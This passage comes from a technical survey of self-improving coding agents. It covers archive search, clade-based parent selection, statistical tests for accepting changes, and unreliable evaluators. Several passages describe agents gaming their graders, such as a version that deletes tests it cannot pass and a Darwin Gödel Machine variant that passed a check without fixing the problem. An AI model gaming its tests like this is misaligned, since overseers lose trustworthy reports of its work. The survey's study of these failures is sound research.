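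The greedy variant, which does build on the best version, recovers 16.7 of the 27 points on SWE-bench and 16 of the 24 on Polyglot. So well over half of the apparent benefit of an archive comes from being able to go back after a bad change. The remaining points, about ten on SWE-bench and eight on Polyglot, may come from also branching from weaker versions.

Even that remainder is uncertain. On Polyglot, eight points is four exercises out of 50. Three runs of the full system averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and the greedy variant's 30.0% is well below their usual range. But Zhang and colleagues give only one greedy result per benchmark and no repeated runs on SWE-bench. Some comparisons were also at unequal cost. The no-archive and fixed-improver runs on SWE-bench cost about $10,000 each, less than half as much as the full system.

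A later comparison found a much smaller advantage. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, compared the Darwin Gödel Machine with SICA, which always builds on its best version. Both systems used newer models, started from the same agent and were allowed 800 task attempts. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3% on 60 SWE-bench tasks and SICA 50.0%, a difference of two tasks, even though SICA ran into repeated errors after 360 attempts and made no further changes. On Polyglot the scores were 27.1% and 25.4%. Keeping old versions is clearly worthwhile because it protects against a bad change, but there is fairly little evidence that branching from weaker versions also helps, at least for coding agents and runs of this length.

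The fixed-improver variant, in which the original agent makes every change, tests a different claim, that the agents became better at modifying code as they evolved. It scored 11 points lower than the full system on SWE-bench, which is some evidence for that claim. In the full system, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% in the variant.

### Judging a version by its descendants

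SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine are both built on the assumption that an agent with a high score will have good descendants. Wang and colleagues tested this on finished search trees by correlating the rating that the search had given each version as a parent with the best score that any of its descendants reached. The correlations were weak, at 0.44 on SWE-bench and 0.27 on Polyglot for SICA, and 0.29 and 0.38 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. For example, a change might raise an agent's score but leave its code hard to modify, while a mediocre agent might have a tidy design that is easy to extend.

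They proposed judging a version by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor together with all its descendants. They took the idea from the biologist Julian Huxley, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine is named after him. Ideally the search would know each version's clade metaproductivity:

CMP(a) = E[ best score in the clade of a when the search ends ]

Under certain assumptions, Wang and colleagues prove that knowing this quantity exactly would be enough to carry out the decisions of Schmidhuber's proof-based Gödel machine. The assumptions include that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, and that finding proofs costs nothing. In practice no one knows the quantity in advance, so they estimate it from the task attempts made so far by everything in the clade:

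estimated CMP(a) = passes in the clade / (passes + failures in the clade)

In this invented tree, each version has attempted 20 tasks:

| Version | Parent | Passed | Own score | Clade's passes | Estimated CMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 8 of 20 | 40% | 65 of 140 | 46% |
| A | Start | 12 of 20 | 60% | 27 of 60 | 45% |
| A1 | A | 7 of 20 | 35% | 7 of 20 | 35% |
| A2 | A | 8 of 20 | 40% | 8 of 20 | 40% |
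| B | Start | 8 of 20 | 40% | 30 of 60 | 50% |
| B1 | B | 11 of 20 | 55% | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| B2 | B | 11 of 20 | 55% | 11 of 20 | 55% |

A greedy search would modify A again, even though both of A's children did worse than A. The clade estimates favour B, B1 and B2, because B1 and B2 improved on their parent, B. The Darwin Gödel Machine's formula would also favour B1 and B2, with a 29% chance of selection each, but only because they score well and have no children, regardless of how their relatives have done.

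The estimate for a version without children is its own score. The estimate is an average over the clade, but the quantity it estimates depends on the clade's best member. A lineage with one excellent agent and many poor ones could therefore look mediocre. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reduces this problem by running more tests on agents that are doing well, which gives them more weight in the average.

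It chooses parents by Thompson sampling, which draws a random number for each version from a distribution around its estimate and picks the version with the highest draw. The fewer tests a clade has had, the wider its distribution, so versions from little-tested clades still have a chance of being picked. As the budget runs down, the distributions narrow and the method increasingly picks the versions with the highest estimates.

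The system also tests versions one task at a time instead of in fixed batches, so it can drop a bad new version after a few failures. After N total task attempts, it creates another version only if N^0.6 is at least the number of versions it already has. This rule allows about 16 versions after 100 attempts and about 55 after 800.

The clade estimate had a correlation of 0.78 with the best descendant's score on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot, well above the figures for SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine. To avoid circular reasoning, Wang and colleagues excluded the version's own results and those of the branch containing its best descendant. The comparison still favors the clade estimate because it uses results from relatives that the search has already created and tested, which a version's own score can't include.

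With the same 800 task attempts as the other two systems, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% on the 60 SWE-bench tasks and 30.5% on Polyglot, only about two tasks better than the Darwin Gödel Machine on each. Its advantage in time was larger, at 517 processor-hours against 1,231 on SWE-bench, though part of that comes from running more work in parallel.

A larger run, with 8,000 attempts on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks that the search had not used, taken from a related benchmark, the evolved agent scored 40.1% and its ancestor 34.8%. The agent improved, but no rival search was run at that scale, so the results don't show that the clade measure was the reason. A search that uses the measure can also stop improving. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that a search of this kind reached a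 plateau on DeepSWE, a newer coding benchmark.

### Combining what different lineages have found

In all of these systems, each version inherits from a single parent. If one branch develops a better search tool and another develops a better way of running tests, no agent will have both unless one branch reinvents the other's improvement. Three systems from 2026 try to fix this by letting the agent that writes the next change see what happened in other branches.

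Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, select two parents at a time and show each of them both parents' past code changes, along with a record of a task that each one failed. Each parent then produces a child. To choose the pair, the system multiplies each agent's score by the square root of its novelty and takes the two agents with the highest results. Novelty is the average distance to the four most similar agents, as in Lehman and Stanley's formula, but the distance depends on which tasks each agent solves. For example, an agent with a score of 0.40 and a novelty of 0.09 gets 0.12, so it ranks above one with a score of 0.50 and a novelty of 0.04, which gets 0.10.

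The researchers compared the group system with their own implementation of the Darwin Gödel Machine, using the same number of agents for each. The group system scored 71.0% on SWE-bench and 88.3% on Polyglot, compared with 56.7% and 68.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Both searches switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the last part of the run, so the rise from a starting score of 20.0% on SWE-bench is not all due to evolution. The difference between the two systems is fairer evidence because they changed models at the same point.

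Weng and colleagues also traced nine useful tools. The group system's best agent had eight of them, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent had five. Other branches of the Darwin Gödel Machine had discovered the missing four, but its best agent never got them. The group system's best agent drew on 17 earlier agents, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's drew on nine.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Huxley-Gödel Machine's way of choosing parents but changes the evidence used for each edit. Sometimes the agent studies a single failure, as before. Sometimes it looks for a recurring fault by comparing its own behaviour on two tasks, at least one of which it failed. It can also compare its failed attempt with another lineage's attempt at the same task. It then works out what the other agent did differently and adapts the idea to its own harness, without copying the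 other agent's code. To make such comparisons possible more often, the system favours testing on tasks that some earlier agent has failed.

Comparing failed tasks narrows down the possible causes. If a failed task depends on five parts of the harness, any of them could be at fault. If a second failed task shares only two of those parts, and both failures have the same cause, the fault must be in one of those two. Liu and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified model in which every part of a harness is either right or wrong.

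The Mendel system and the Huxley-Gödel Machine each had 200 task attempts and 24 edits, and both used the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Mendel scored 78.3% on SWE-bench and 93.2% on Polyglot, compared with 73.3% and 77.9% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine. The harness Mendel evolved on Polyglot also raised the score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, from 16.7% to 26.7%, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine's harness lowered it to 13.3%.

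Removing the comparison between lineages cut the Polyglot score to 74.6%, and removing the comparison between tasks cut it to 79.7%. The first figure is odd because the Mendel system without the lineage comparison still has more evidence than the Huxley-Gödel Machine, yet it scored about three points lower. Differences of that size may just be variation between runs, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could run only a few repeats. The 15-point lead on Polyglot is harder to explain by such variation.

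Yan, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *The View from Nowhere*, measured how much these searches leave unused. In one run of Group-Evolving Agents on 60 tasks, the best agent could not solve 9 that at least one other agent had solved. Their method, Population-Centered Evolution, has a model compare every available agent's attempt at a task the parent has also attempted. The model passes on a count of the outcomes, a guess at what separates success from failure, and a list of files to check. The guess is then checked against the parent's own code and records before anything changes.

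On one task from Django, for example, 17 agents produced 6 correct patches, 10 empty ones and one that only changed tests. Some earlier versions had allowed more retries, which had not reliably helped. The comparison showed that an agent could finish without checking whether it had written any patch, so the next version added that check.

Yan and colleagues compared their method with Group-Evolving Agents in two runs on SWE-bench and three on Polyglot, using the same models, starting harness and parent selection. On both benchmarks, their worst run scored higher during the search than the best Group-Evolving Agents run. The average gap between what the best agent solved and what all the agents solved together shrank from 14.2 points to 10.0 on SWE-bench and from 14.4 to 0.6 on Polyglot. The main runs also used 36% fewer tokens on SWE-bench and 59% fewer on Polyglot.

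The table lists the scores for all three systems. The models and task sets differ from row to row, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| System | Rival | What both had in common | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-Evolving Agents | Darwin Gödel Machine | Number of agents, schedule of models | 71.0% against 56.7% | 88.3% against 68.3% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Model, task attempts, edits | 78.3% against 73.3% | 93.2% against 77.9% |
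| Population-Centered Evolution | Group-Evolving Agents | Models, generations, parent selection | 72.1% against 68.9% | 96.7% against 90.8% |

Better use of the archive gave higher scores in all six comparisons. In five of them the lead was at least five points, compared with the two or three points between the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA in Wang and colleagues' test. This suggests that an archive of coding agents is more useful as a record of what has worked and failed than as a stock of alternative parents. Yan and colleagues' results on Polyglot also support this. In a run of twenty generations, their system had an agent that solved all 60 search tasks by the second generation, when it had at most three earlier versions to learn from, so the search had little need of alternative parents as stepping stones.

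The amount of evidence can't explain such a quick result either, since Group-Evolving Agents would already have used two of those three versions. Yan and colleagues credit the comparison itself. When they supplied separate summaries of every agent's attempt, with no comparison between them, the search did about as well as it did with information from the parents alone.

SWE-bench is a harder test of both ideas. Even with the comparisons, the best agent solved 45 of the 60 search tasks, and all the agents together solved 51, so combining lineages could add at most six. To solve the nine tasks that no agent solved, the search still has to find something new, and a version that looks unpromising now may lead to it.

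## Telling a real improvement from a lucky score

A search that ranks versions by their scores on a few dozen tasks will sometimes choose one that was only lucky. The Gödel machine avoids this by requiring a proof before any change. As Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes it, the machine starts with one program that acts to earn reward and another that searches for proofs. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its own starting code, how its environment may behave, what each computation costs and what counts as reward. The proof searcher looks for a program that would rewrite the machine, together with a proof that

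u(rewrite now) > u(keep running the current code)

where u is the reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. Once it has both, it runs the program, which may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side of the inequality includes both the current code's present performance and the value of any rewrites it would find later if it kept searching. Suppose one rewrite makes the machine 10% faster but deletes the part of the proof searcher that was about to find a way to double its speed. The machine would do better to wait, but a proof that compared only present speeds would justify the rewrite. Because the required proof also covers the continued search, Schmidhuber can show that any rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, in the sense that making it now is worth more than waiting for an alternative.

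Some of these proofs could be short. To justify a rewrite that doubles a subroutine's speed, the machine only has to prove which side of the inequality is larger, without calculating either side. But any consistent set of axioms that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to skip some good rewrites.

Systems built on learned models face a much bigger practical obstacle. To prove that rewording a bug-repairing agent's instructions will help, someone would need axioms describing how a foundation model with billions of weights responds to each wording, and which bugs people will bring to the agent. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) locates the difficulty in getting a suitable model and proof for a complex learning system. Uncertainty alone doesn't rule out a proof, since axioms can include probabilities.

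Builders therefore replace the proof with a measurement. They run the old and new versions on some tasks and compare the results. This requires no theory of how the model works, but it requires test runs and sometimes gives the wrong answer. It also shows less than the proof would, because it usually covers only how well the two versions do the tasks, not what further searching might have found.

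### The best of eighty identical agents

Suppose a system makes 80 edits that have no effect at all. Each of the 80 resulting agents has a 40% chance of solving any task, and each attempts 50 tasks. The standard deviation of one agent's score is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50), or 6.9 percentage points. The highest of 80 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.43 standard deviations above the mean, so

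expected best score ≈ 40 + 2.43 × 6.9 ≈ 57%.

Someone who looked only at the best-scoring agent would see a 17-point gain that was entirely due to luck. With 200 tasks per agent, the standard deviation halves and the expected best score falls to about 48%. With 800 tasks, it would still be about 44%.

Giving the winner a longer test removes only part of the bias if that test includes the tasks used to select it. Suppose the winner attempts 150 new tasks and the system pools all 200 results. Its expected score is 57% on the old tasks and 40% on the new ones, or 44% overall. The Darwin Gödel Machine's staged tests have this weakness, since an agent's 200-task score includes the 60 tasks used to decide whether it got the longer test.

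Rerunning the 50 old tasks would remove the luck in this example, because the agents are identical. In a real search, a version may also happen to suit those 50 bugs better than bugs in general, and rerunning them would not remove that advantage. An unbiased score requires tasks that were not used to choose the winner.

Real versions do differ, so a winner is usually partly good and partly lucky. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, estimate the proportions with a formula that animal breeders use to predict how much of a selected group's advantage its offspring will inherit:

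expected real lead = s² / (s² + e²) × measured lead

Here s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true quality, e is the standard deviation of the measurement error, and the lead is how far a version scores above the candidates' average. If s is 3 points and e is 6.9, a version that scores 10 points above the average is probably only about 1.6 points above it in true quality.

Hu and Tang measured how far selection scores overstate accuracy in loops where small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current one on a fixed set of selection tasks. With 16 selection tasks, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out tasks. With 256 selection tasks, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In other runs, which started from an instruction that was already good and used 16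 selection tasks, the selection score rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on two classification benchmarks, while held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

Scoring the starting instruction and the current one on tasks that the loop has never used for selection removes the average bias from the reported gain. Hu and Tang did this with 64 tasks, which used a tenth of the nominal evaluation budget for a loop with 16 selection tasks. A single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points, so the check can expose a large false gain but is too imprecise to confirm a small real one.

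### Comparing two versions on the same tasks

A test comparing two versions is more precise if both attempt the same tasks, because neither can then get an easier set. Tasks that both solve or both fail don't show which version is better, so the comparison depends only on tasks that one solves and the other fails. If an edit has no effect, either version is equally likely to be the one that solves each of these tasks.

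The test in *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) treats these tasks as a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 whenever only the new version succeeds, and halves it whenever only the old one does. It accepts the new version if the stake reaches 20, which takes eight wins in a row or a longer run of mixed results. If the new version is no better, the bets are at best fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This limit holds however often the system checks the stake, so it can stop testing as soon as the stake reaches 20.

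ZayxShawn compared PACE with keeping any edit that raised the score. In each round, a separate language model proposed one edit to the prompt of a small Qwen model, in a setting where no large improvement was available. Keeping every higher-scoring edit led to 13 to 21 changes per run, and an audit on 120 fresh problems found that 72% to 100% of them were not improvements. PACE averaged less than one change per run. The weakest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy under the simpler rule, but each model had only three runs. Hu and Tang saw a similar decline in their exploratory runs, but it did not recur in their larger, pre-registered experiment.

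PACE limits the chance of error in each decision but not over a whole run. If a system tests 80 useless edits and each has a 5% chance of passing, it will accept four on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of accepting at least one is 98%.

### A budget for mistakes

Wu and colleagues' Statistical Gödel Machine limits the chance of ever accepting a new version that is no better than the current one. It can use any method and any earlier results to find a candidate, but it confirms the candidate in a separate test. For that test, it freezes both versions, sets aside a share of a fixed error budget, and compares the two on freshly drawn tasks. If the evidence meets the threshold set by that share of the budget, the candidate replaces the current version. Otherwise the current version stays, and the system doesn't get that share back.

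Let δ be the whole budget, say 5%. One way to divide it is to give the k-th confirmation attempt

αₖ = δ / (k(k + 1)).

The first attempt then gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. Since 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the shares add up to no more than δ however many attempts there are.

The theorem says that the chance of ever making a false acceptance is at most δ. To prove it, let Hₖ mean that the k-th candidate is no better than the incumbent, and Aₖ that the system accepts it. A valid test accepts such a candidate with probability at most αₖ, whatever happened before, so

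P(Hₖ and Aₖ) ≤ αₖ.

The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Therefore

P(at least one false acceptance) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ δ.

The last step doesn't require the attempts to be independent, so each candidate can depend on everything the system has learned so far. But the system must choose the candidate before it draws the tasks for the confirmation test.

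With a 5% budget, there is at least a 95% chance that every accepted change is a real improvement on the chosen measure. The theorem doesn't ensure that the system will accept any changes, because it holds even for a system that rejects every candidate. It also doesn't protect against a version that raises its score by gaming the test, since that rise would appear on fresh tasks too.

### What the confirmation test achieved

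Wu and colleagues tried the method on a problem small enough that they knew the true value of every change. A program estimated the integrals of 36 functions by dividing each into 8 to 64 intervals. Its true score was the share of the 36 estimates that fell within a given error tolerance. Each proposal changed the number of intervals, and a quick screen compared the old and new settings on eight random tasks. Under some policies, a confirmation test followed on up to 1,024 more tasks. The researchers simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds for each tolerance.

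| Tolerance | Policy | Runs with a false acceptance | Final true score | Paired tasks per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Screen only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| 0.001 | Confirm, 5% error allowed per test | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| 0.001 | Confirm, 5% budget for the whole run | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| 0.001 | Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |
| 0.0001 | Screen only | 0% | 61.0% | 320 |
| 0.0001 | Confirm, 5% error allowed per test | 0% | 61.0% | 859 |
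| 0.0001 | Confirm, 5% budget for the whole run | 0% | 61.0% | 1,021 |
| 0.0001 | Reject everything | 0% | 33.3% | 0 |

At the looser tolerance, confirmation eliminated the false acceptances, but the final score rose by less than two points and the run needed about nine times as many paired tasks. Sharing one budget across the run was no better than testing each change at 5%. At the tighter tolerance, the screen alone made no mistakes, so the extra tests were unnecessary.

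A second simulation included changes with no effect and did show a difference between the two confirmation policies. The shared budget cut the proportion of runs with a false acceptance from 3–4% to at most 0.2%. However, nearly all the errors it prevented were harmless acceptances of changes with no effect, and it also rejected more real improvements. In one setting where the largest available gains were small, it accepted 0.32 real improvements per run on average, against 1.30 for separate 5% tests, and finished with about a quarter of the total gain.

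Wu and colleagues also used the method to train an image classifier. The first candidate, trained further at a lower learning rate, beat the incumbent by 11.9 points on 25,000 paired draws and replaced it. The next candidate had scored 0.4 points higher than the incumbent during development. In confirmation, only the candidate was right on 401 draws and only the incumbent was right on 405, so the system rejected the candidate. These two decisions show that the procedure can work in real training, but they provide little evidence about its error rate over a long run.

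### How many tasks it takes

Classifying 25,000 images took the researchers about half a minute, but a coding agent may need many minutes and several dollars for a single bug. Wu and colleagues give a number of paired tasks that is enough to detect a true gain μ with probability 1 − β, when the chance of a false acceptance may be at most α:

n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

Detecting a gain of 5 points with 80% probability, at a 5% false-positive rate, takes about 7,200 paired tasks. Here μ is 0.05, α is 0.05 and β is 0.2, so √ln(1/α) is 1.73, √ln(1/β) is 1.27, and the square of their sum is about 9. Multiplying that by 2/μ², which is 800, gives 7,200. A gain of 1 point would need 25 times as many tasks.

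This number is sufficient but not necessary. The formula assumes only that the difference between the versions on each task is between −1 and 1, so it has to allow for versions that disagree on almost everything. An edited agent usually agrees with its parent on most tasks. Suppose they differ on 15% of tasks, with the new version ahead on 10% and the old one on 5%. A standard approximation for paired tests then gives much lower numbers:

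| Test | Error allowed | Enough in every case | Approximate need if versions differ on 15% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single test with the whole budget | 5% | 7,200 | 370 |
| First attempt under the shared budget | 2.5% | 8,100 | 470 |
| Tenth attempt under the shared budget | 0.045% | 13,100 | 1,030 |

Running two versions on even the smallest number of tasks, 370, would cost about $4,300 at the Darwin Gödel Machine's rate of about $350 for 60 tasks. Running them on 7,200 tasks would cost about $84,000. The Darwin Gödel Machine's entire SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, which would not have been enough to confirm each of its changes to this standard.

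### False acceptances against missed gains

For a fixed number of tasks, a stricter test rejects more lucky versions but also more real improvements. On 16 tasks, for example, a change needs at least five wins and no losses to pass a conventional paired test at the 5% level. That is a measured gain of 31 percentage points, which few single edits will produce.

Hu and Tang found that stricter rules did not improve whole runs. With 16 selection tasks, a rule that calibrated its threshold on pilot runs finished 2.1 points below the loop that kept any higher score. A rule that chose a candidate on half the tasks and confirmed it on the other half finished 1.6 points below, and either difference could be due to chance. The conventional test did clearly worse on TREC, a question-classification benchmark, where it finished 7.4 points lower with one model and 12.3 points lower with another. Using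 256 selection tasks instead of 16 raised the true gains on TREC by 6 to 11 points but did not raise them on a set of school mathematics problems.

PACE did better in ZayxShawn's experiments, perhaps because its task there was easier. In one set, removing a harmful instruction from the starting prompt produced a very large gain, and PACE made that change and no others. When the available gain was about 18 points, PACE captured 14, while keeping every version that scored higher captured all 18 but also let in some harmful edits. A strict test probably works best when useful changes are few and large, and worst when progress comes from many small ones.

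The right balance also depends on the consequences of a mistake. A research system with an archive can return to an earlier version, so accepting a useless change mostly wastes some time. It seems sensible to accept changes fairly freely during the search and save the careful test for the final version. That test can use the whole error budget, and the total gain is larger and so easier to detect. Detecting a total gain of 20 points takes only about 450 paired tasks by Wu and colleagues' formula. Confirming each change matters more in a product that installs every change for its users.

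### Gates for agents that rewrite their harness

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) presents SEA, a system developed at JPMorgan Chase that adapts the Statistical Gödel Machine's test to changes in an agent's harness. SEA runs the old and new harnesses on the same tasks and calculates a cautious lower estimate of the gain. It then subtracts a penalty for how far the change shifts the distribution of rewards, and accepts the change if the result is no worse than a small permitted loss. A slightly harmful edit can therefore pass, and Wu and colleagues warn that such losses can accumulate when a system repeatedly approves changes under this kind of rule. Sengupta reuses published statistical tools but doesn't prove that the combination is safe when the agent itself proposes the changes.

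The test was also slow. A round with it took about 90 minutes, compared with about 7 for the rest of the system, so Sengupta turned it off in the full runs. On 52 SWE-bench tasks with GPT-5.5, the full system without the test solved 34, and a control with all the algorithms off solved 29. A separate run with only the test turned on solved 36, even though the test accepted no edits and the agent therefore kept the same configuration as the control. Sengupta attributes that score to luck. Since two runs of the same configuration differed by seven tasks, the full system's five-task gain could easily be luck too.

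Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, address the risk that an agent learns to solve tasks it used to fail but forgets how to solve others. Their framework, also known as Safe Harness, has two requirements. The new version must gain enough on tasks the old one failed, and its results on tasks the old one solved must not change much. If Z is the old version's failure rate, L is what the formerly failed tasks add to the overall score, and D is the average size of the change on the others, then

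overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z) × D.

For an agent that fails 40% of its tasks, an L of 8 points and a D of 5 points guarantee an overall gain of at least 5 points, because changes on the tasks it already solved can lower the score by at most 3. The rule also subtracts a margin for measurement error. As in the Statistical Gödel Machine, the error probabilities of each decision add up over a run. Cai and colleagues use this to show that, with high probability, the total gain is at least the sum of the gains guaranteed at each step.

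This caution puts a ceiling on how far the agent can improve. Suppose an agent already solves 96% of its tasks and the rule allows an average change of 5 points on those. The rule has to guard against a loss of up to 4.8 points, but only 4 points are left to gain, so it can't accept even a perfect successor. Cai and colleagues offer a second rule that subtracts the losses it estimates for the particular candidate instead of the largest loss allowed. That lifts the ceiling, but the remaining gains are small and take more testing to confirm. In the worst case, for a given failure rate, the number of test runs must grow at least in inverse proportion to the distance from a perfect score.

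They also tried their approach on DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming problems. Three ways of proposing changes produced 288 outputs, and each valid candidate attempted 48 validation tasks. Only two of the 288 passed. On separate audit tasks, between 26% and 39% of each method's outputs appeared to meet the same target for gains and changes, though these estimates are very uncertain. An output could also meet the target without an overall gain, because the target allowed large changes on tasks the old agent had solved.

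The evidence is stronger for one rejected candidate. In validation, its estimated gain from previously failed tasks was 14.6 points, but the cautious lower estimate was 3.8, below the required 5. When Cai and colleagues ran it again on the audit tasks, the results supported an overall improvement of at least 5.6 points. The agent had produced a useful change, but 48 tasks were too few to confirm it.

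## Choosing a test the system cannot game or outgrow

With more tasks, Cai and colleagues' rule would probably have accepted the useful change it rejected, but adding tasks doesn't help when the scoring is wrong. If a grader accepts a certain kind of broken patch, it will accept that kind on new tasks too, and a system that searches for higher scores is likely to find such patches.

Suppose a search has produced 100 versions of a bug-repairing agent. Ninety-nine of them repair between 35% and 50% of bugs, and their scores match their repair rates. The hundredth repairs only 30%, but it scores 70% because it deletes tests it can't pass and the grader counts a missing test as a pass. A search that keeps the highest scorer will always select this version, whereas picking at random would select it only 1% of the time.

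### How selection finds the faults

*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists at least four ways that optimizing a measure can spoil it, including the winner's curse. How much harm selection does depends on the size of the errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the effect is very weak when errors follow a normal distribution. When very large errors are common enough, higher scores among the top scorers go with lower true quality. An exploitable test is closer to the second case, because an exploit produces a rare but very large error.

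Small errors in the tests also add up on hard tasks. Suppose an agent fixes a particular bug in only 2% of its attempts, and every correct patch passes the tests, but so do 5% of wrong ones. The agent makes several attempts and submits a randomly chosen patch from those that passed.

| Attempts | Nothing passes | Submits a correct patch | Submits a wrong patch | Correct, if the tests were perfect |
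|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 2% | 5% | 2% |
| 10 | 49% | 15% | 36% | 18% |
| 50 | 3% | 28% | 69% | 64% |

The numbers come from a formula that Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves for this kind of selection. If a is the chance that an attempt is correct and passes, and s is the chance that it passes at all, then after N attempts

chance of submitting a correct patch = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

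More attempts bring the last factor close to 1, but the result never exceeds a/s, the share of passing patches that are correct. Here that share is 0.02/0.069, or 29%. For an easier bug that the agent fixes in 30% of its attempts, the share is 90% with the same tests. So a test that works well on tasks a system can already do may be a poor guide on tasks it is only starting to solve.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found this pattern when human experts rechecked mathematical solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted. When a model needed two attempts to produce both an accepted and a rejected solution, the experts judged 28% of the accepted ones wrong. The share rose to 35% at three or four attempts and 49% at five to eight. Two model judges also rechecked solutions from these groups, and they judged only 24% and 13% wrong in the hardest group, where the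 model had needed five to eight attempts.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured how verifier errors affect accuracy by flipping some of a perfect verifier's verdicts. A small model wrote 32 answers to each school mathematics problem, and the verifier picked one. Accuracy was 77% with the perfect verifier, 53% when 10% of its verdicts were flipped and 29% when 30% were. A single answer with no selection was right 21% of the time, the same as with a verifier that checked only the format of the answers. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) also counts the harm from wrong answers. When that harm was set at ten times the benefit of a right answer, the best number of attempts was zero for almost all the models studied.

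The same thing happens with learned graders. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that as optimization gets stronger, true quality rises to a peak and then falls, while the learned score keeps rising. It fitted smooth curves to this pattern, both for picking the best of many answers and for reinforcement learning. Self-modifying agents can do this too. In a side study on stopping made-up tool results, one version of the Darwin Gödel Machine satisfied the check without solving the problem.

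### What each kind of evaluator can miss

Chen and colleagues rank automatic evaluators from most to least reliable: proof checkers, tests that run the code, learned judges, and a model's confidence in its own answers. The more reliable kinds cover fewer tasks. A proof checker can't grade an essay, for example, while a language model will grade any output.

| Evaluator | What a pass establishes | What it can miss |
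|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The proof establishes the formal statement | A formal statement that doesn't match what people meant |
| Executable tests | The program gives the right results on the tested inputs | Failures on other inputs, and code that is hard to maintain |
| Simulator | The design works under the simulator's rules | Anything the rules leave out or get wrong |
| Human labels | A person found the output acceptable | Mistakes that people overlook, and outputs unlike those they labelled |
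| Model judge | The output looks right to the model | Plausible mistakes, including ones that fool other models |

Eurisko's crews of 101, which exploited a rule of the war game, are an example of the simulator problem. Human labels are slow to collect, so self-improving systems mostly use a fixed set of past human decisions to check a faster judge.

Model judges agreed with people about 80% of the time in the best-known early comparison, according to Chen and colleagues. But that is an average over ordinary answers, not the unusual ones that selection picks. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a model write 16 programs for each of 120 problems and then submit one that it judged correct. With one program per problem, the judge's approval rate was 20 percentage points higher than the pass rate on hidden tests. With 16, the gap was 59 points, because approval rose sharply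 while the pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%.

Adding more judges helps less when they make the same mistakes, as model judges tend to do. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, proves that a majority vote over repeated runs of a randomized check is more reliable than a single run, but only if the runs are independent and the check is right more often than not. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fooled at least six of eight judges, so a majority vote would have accepted that third.

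A builder should use the most reliable evaluator the task allows and give weaker ones a smaller role. For a coding agent, a model judge that can only reject patches is fairly safe as long as patches must also pass the tests. It may reject some good patches, but it can't let through one that fails the tests.

### Hiding the score that decides

An agent needs feedback to know what to fix, but feedback also shows it what the evaluator rewards. The usual solution is to use different tasks for feedback and for selection. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, by Iacob and colleagues, splits each set of tasks three ways. The editor, the part of the system that writes the edits, can ask for results on the training tasks. The search chooses versions by their scores on validation tasks, which the editor never sees. The researchers use the remaining tasks only after the search has finished. For the coding benchmark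 DeepSWE, they used 28 tasks for training, 57 for validation and 28 for the final test, with no code repository in more than one group. AIDE² also keeps the grades it uses for selection private.

The third set is still necessary because, even with its scores hidden, the validation set favours versions that happen to suit its tasks.

Splitting the tasks doesn't expose a grader fault that affects all of them. Finding that fault requires a different evaluator, such as a person who reads a sample of the patches.

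An agent can safely receive much more feedback if the evaluator is exact. Lu tested a program that repaired small logical formulas, using a checker that tried every possible input. Showing the program an input on which its last candidate had failed cut the average number of checks needed to find a repair from 1,094 to about 10. The feedback couldn't lead the program to a false solution, because the checker would have rejected it.

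### When the test has to change

A fixed evaluator stops being useful if the system outgrows it. In one of Iacob and colleagues' experiments, an agent wrote scientific papers for a fixed model reviewer. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 of the agent's validation papers, so the score could no longer be used to distinguish good writers from better ones. Other tasks have no existing evaluator. No benchmark can score a newly written paper directly, but a reviewer can be tested against records of which past papers human reviewers accepted.

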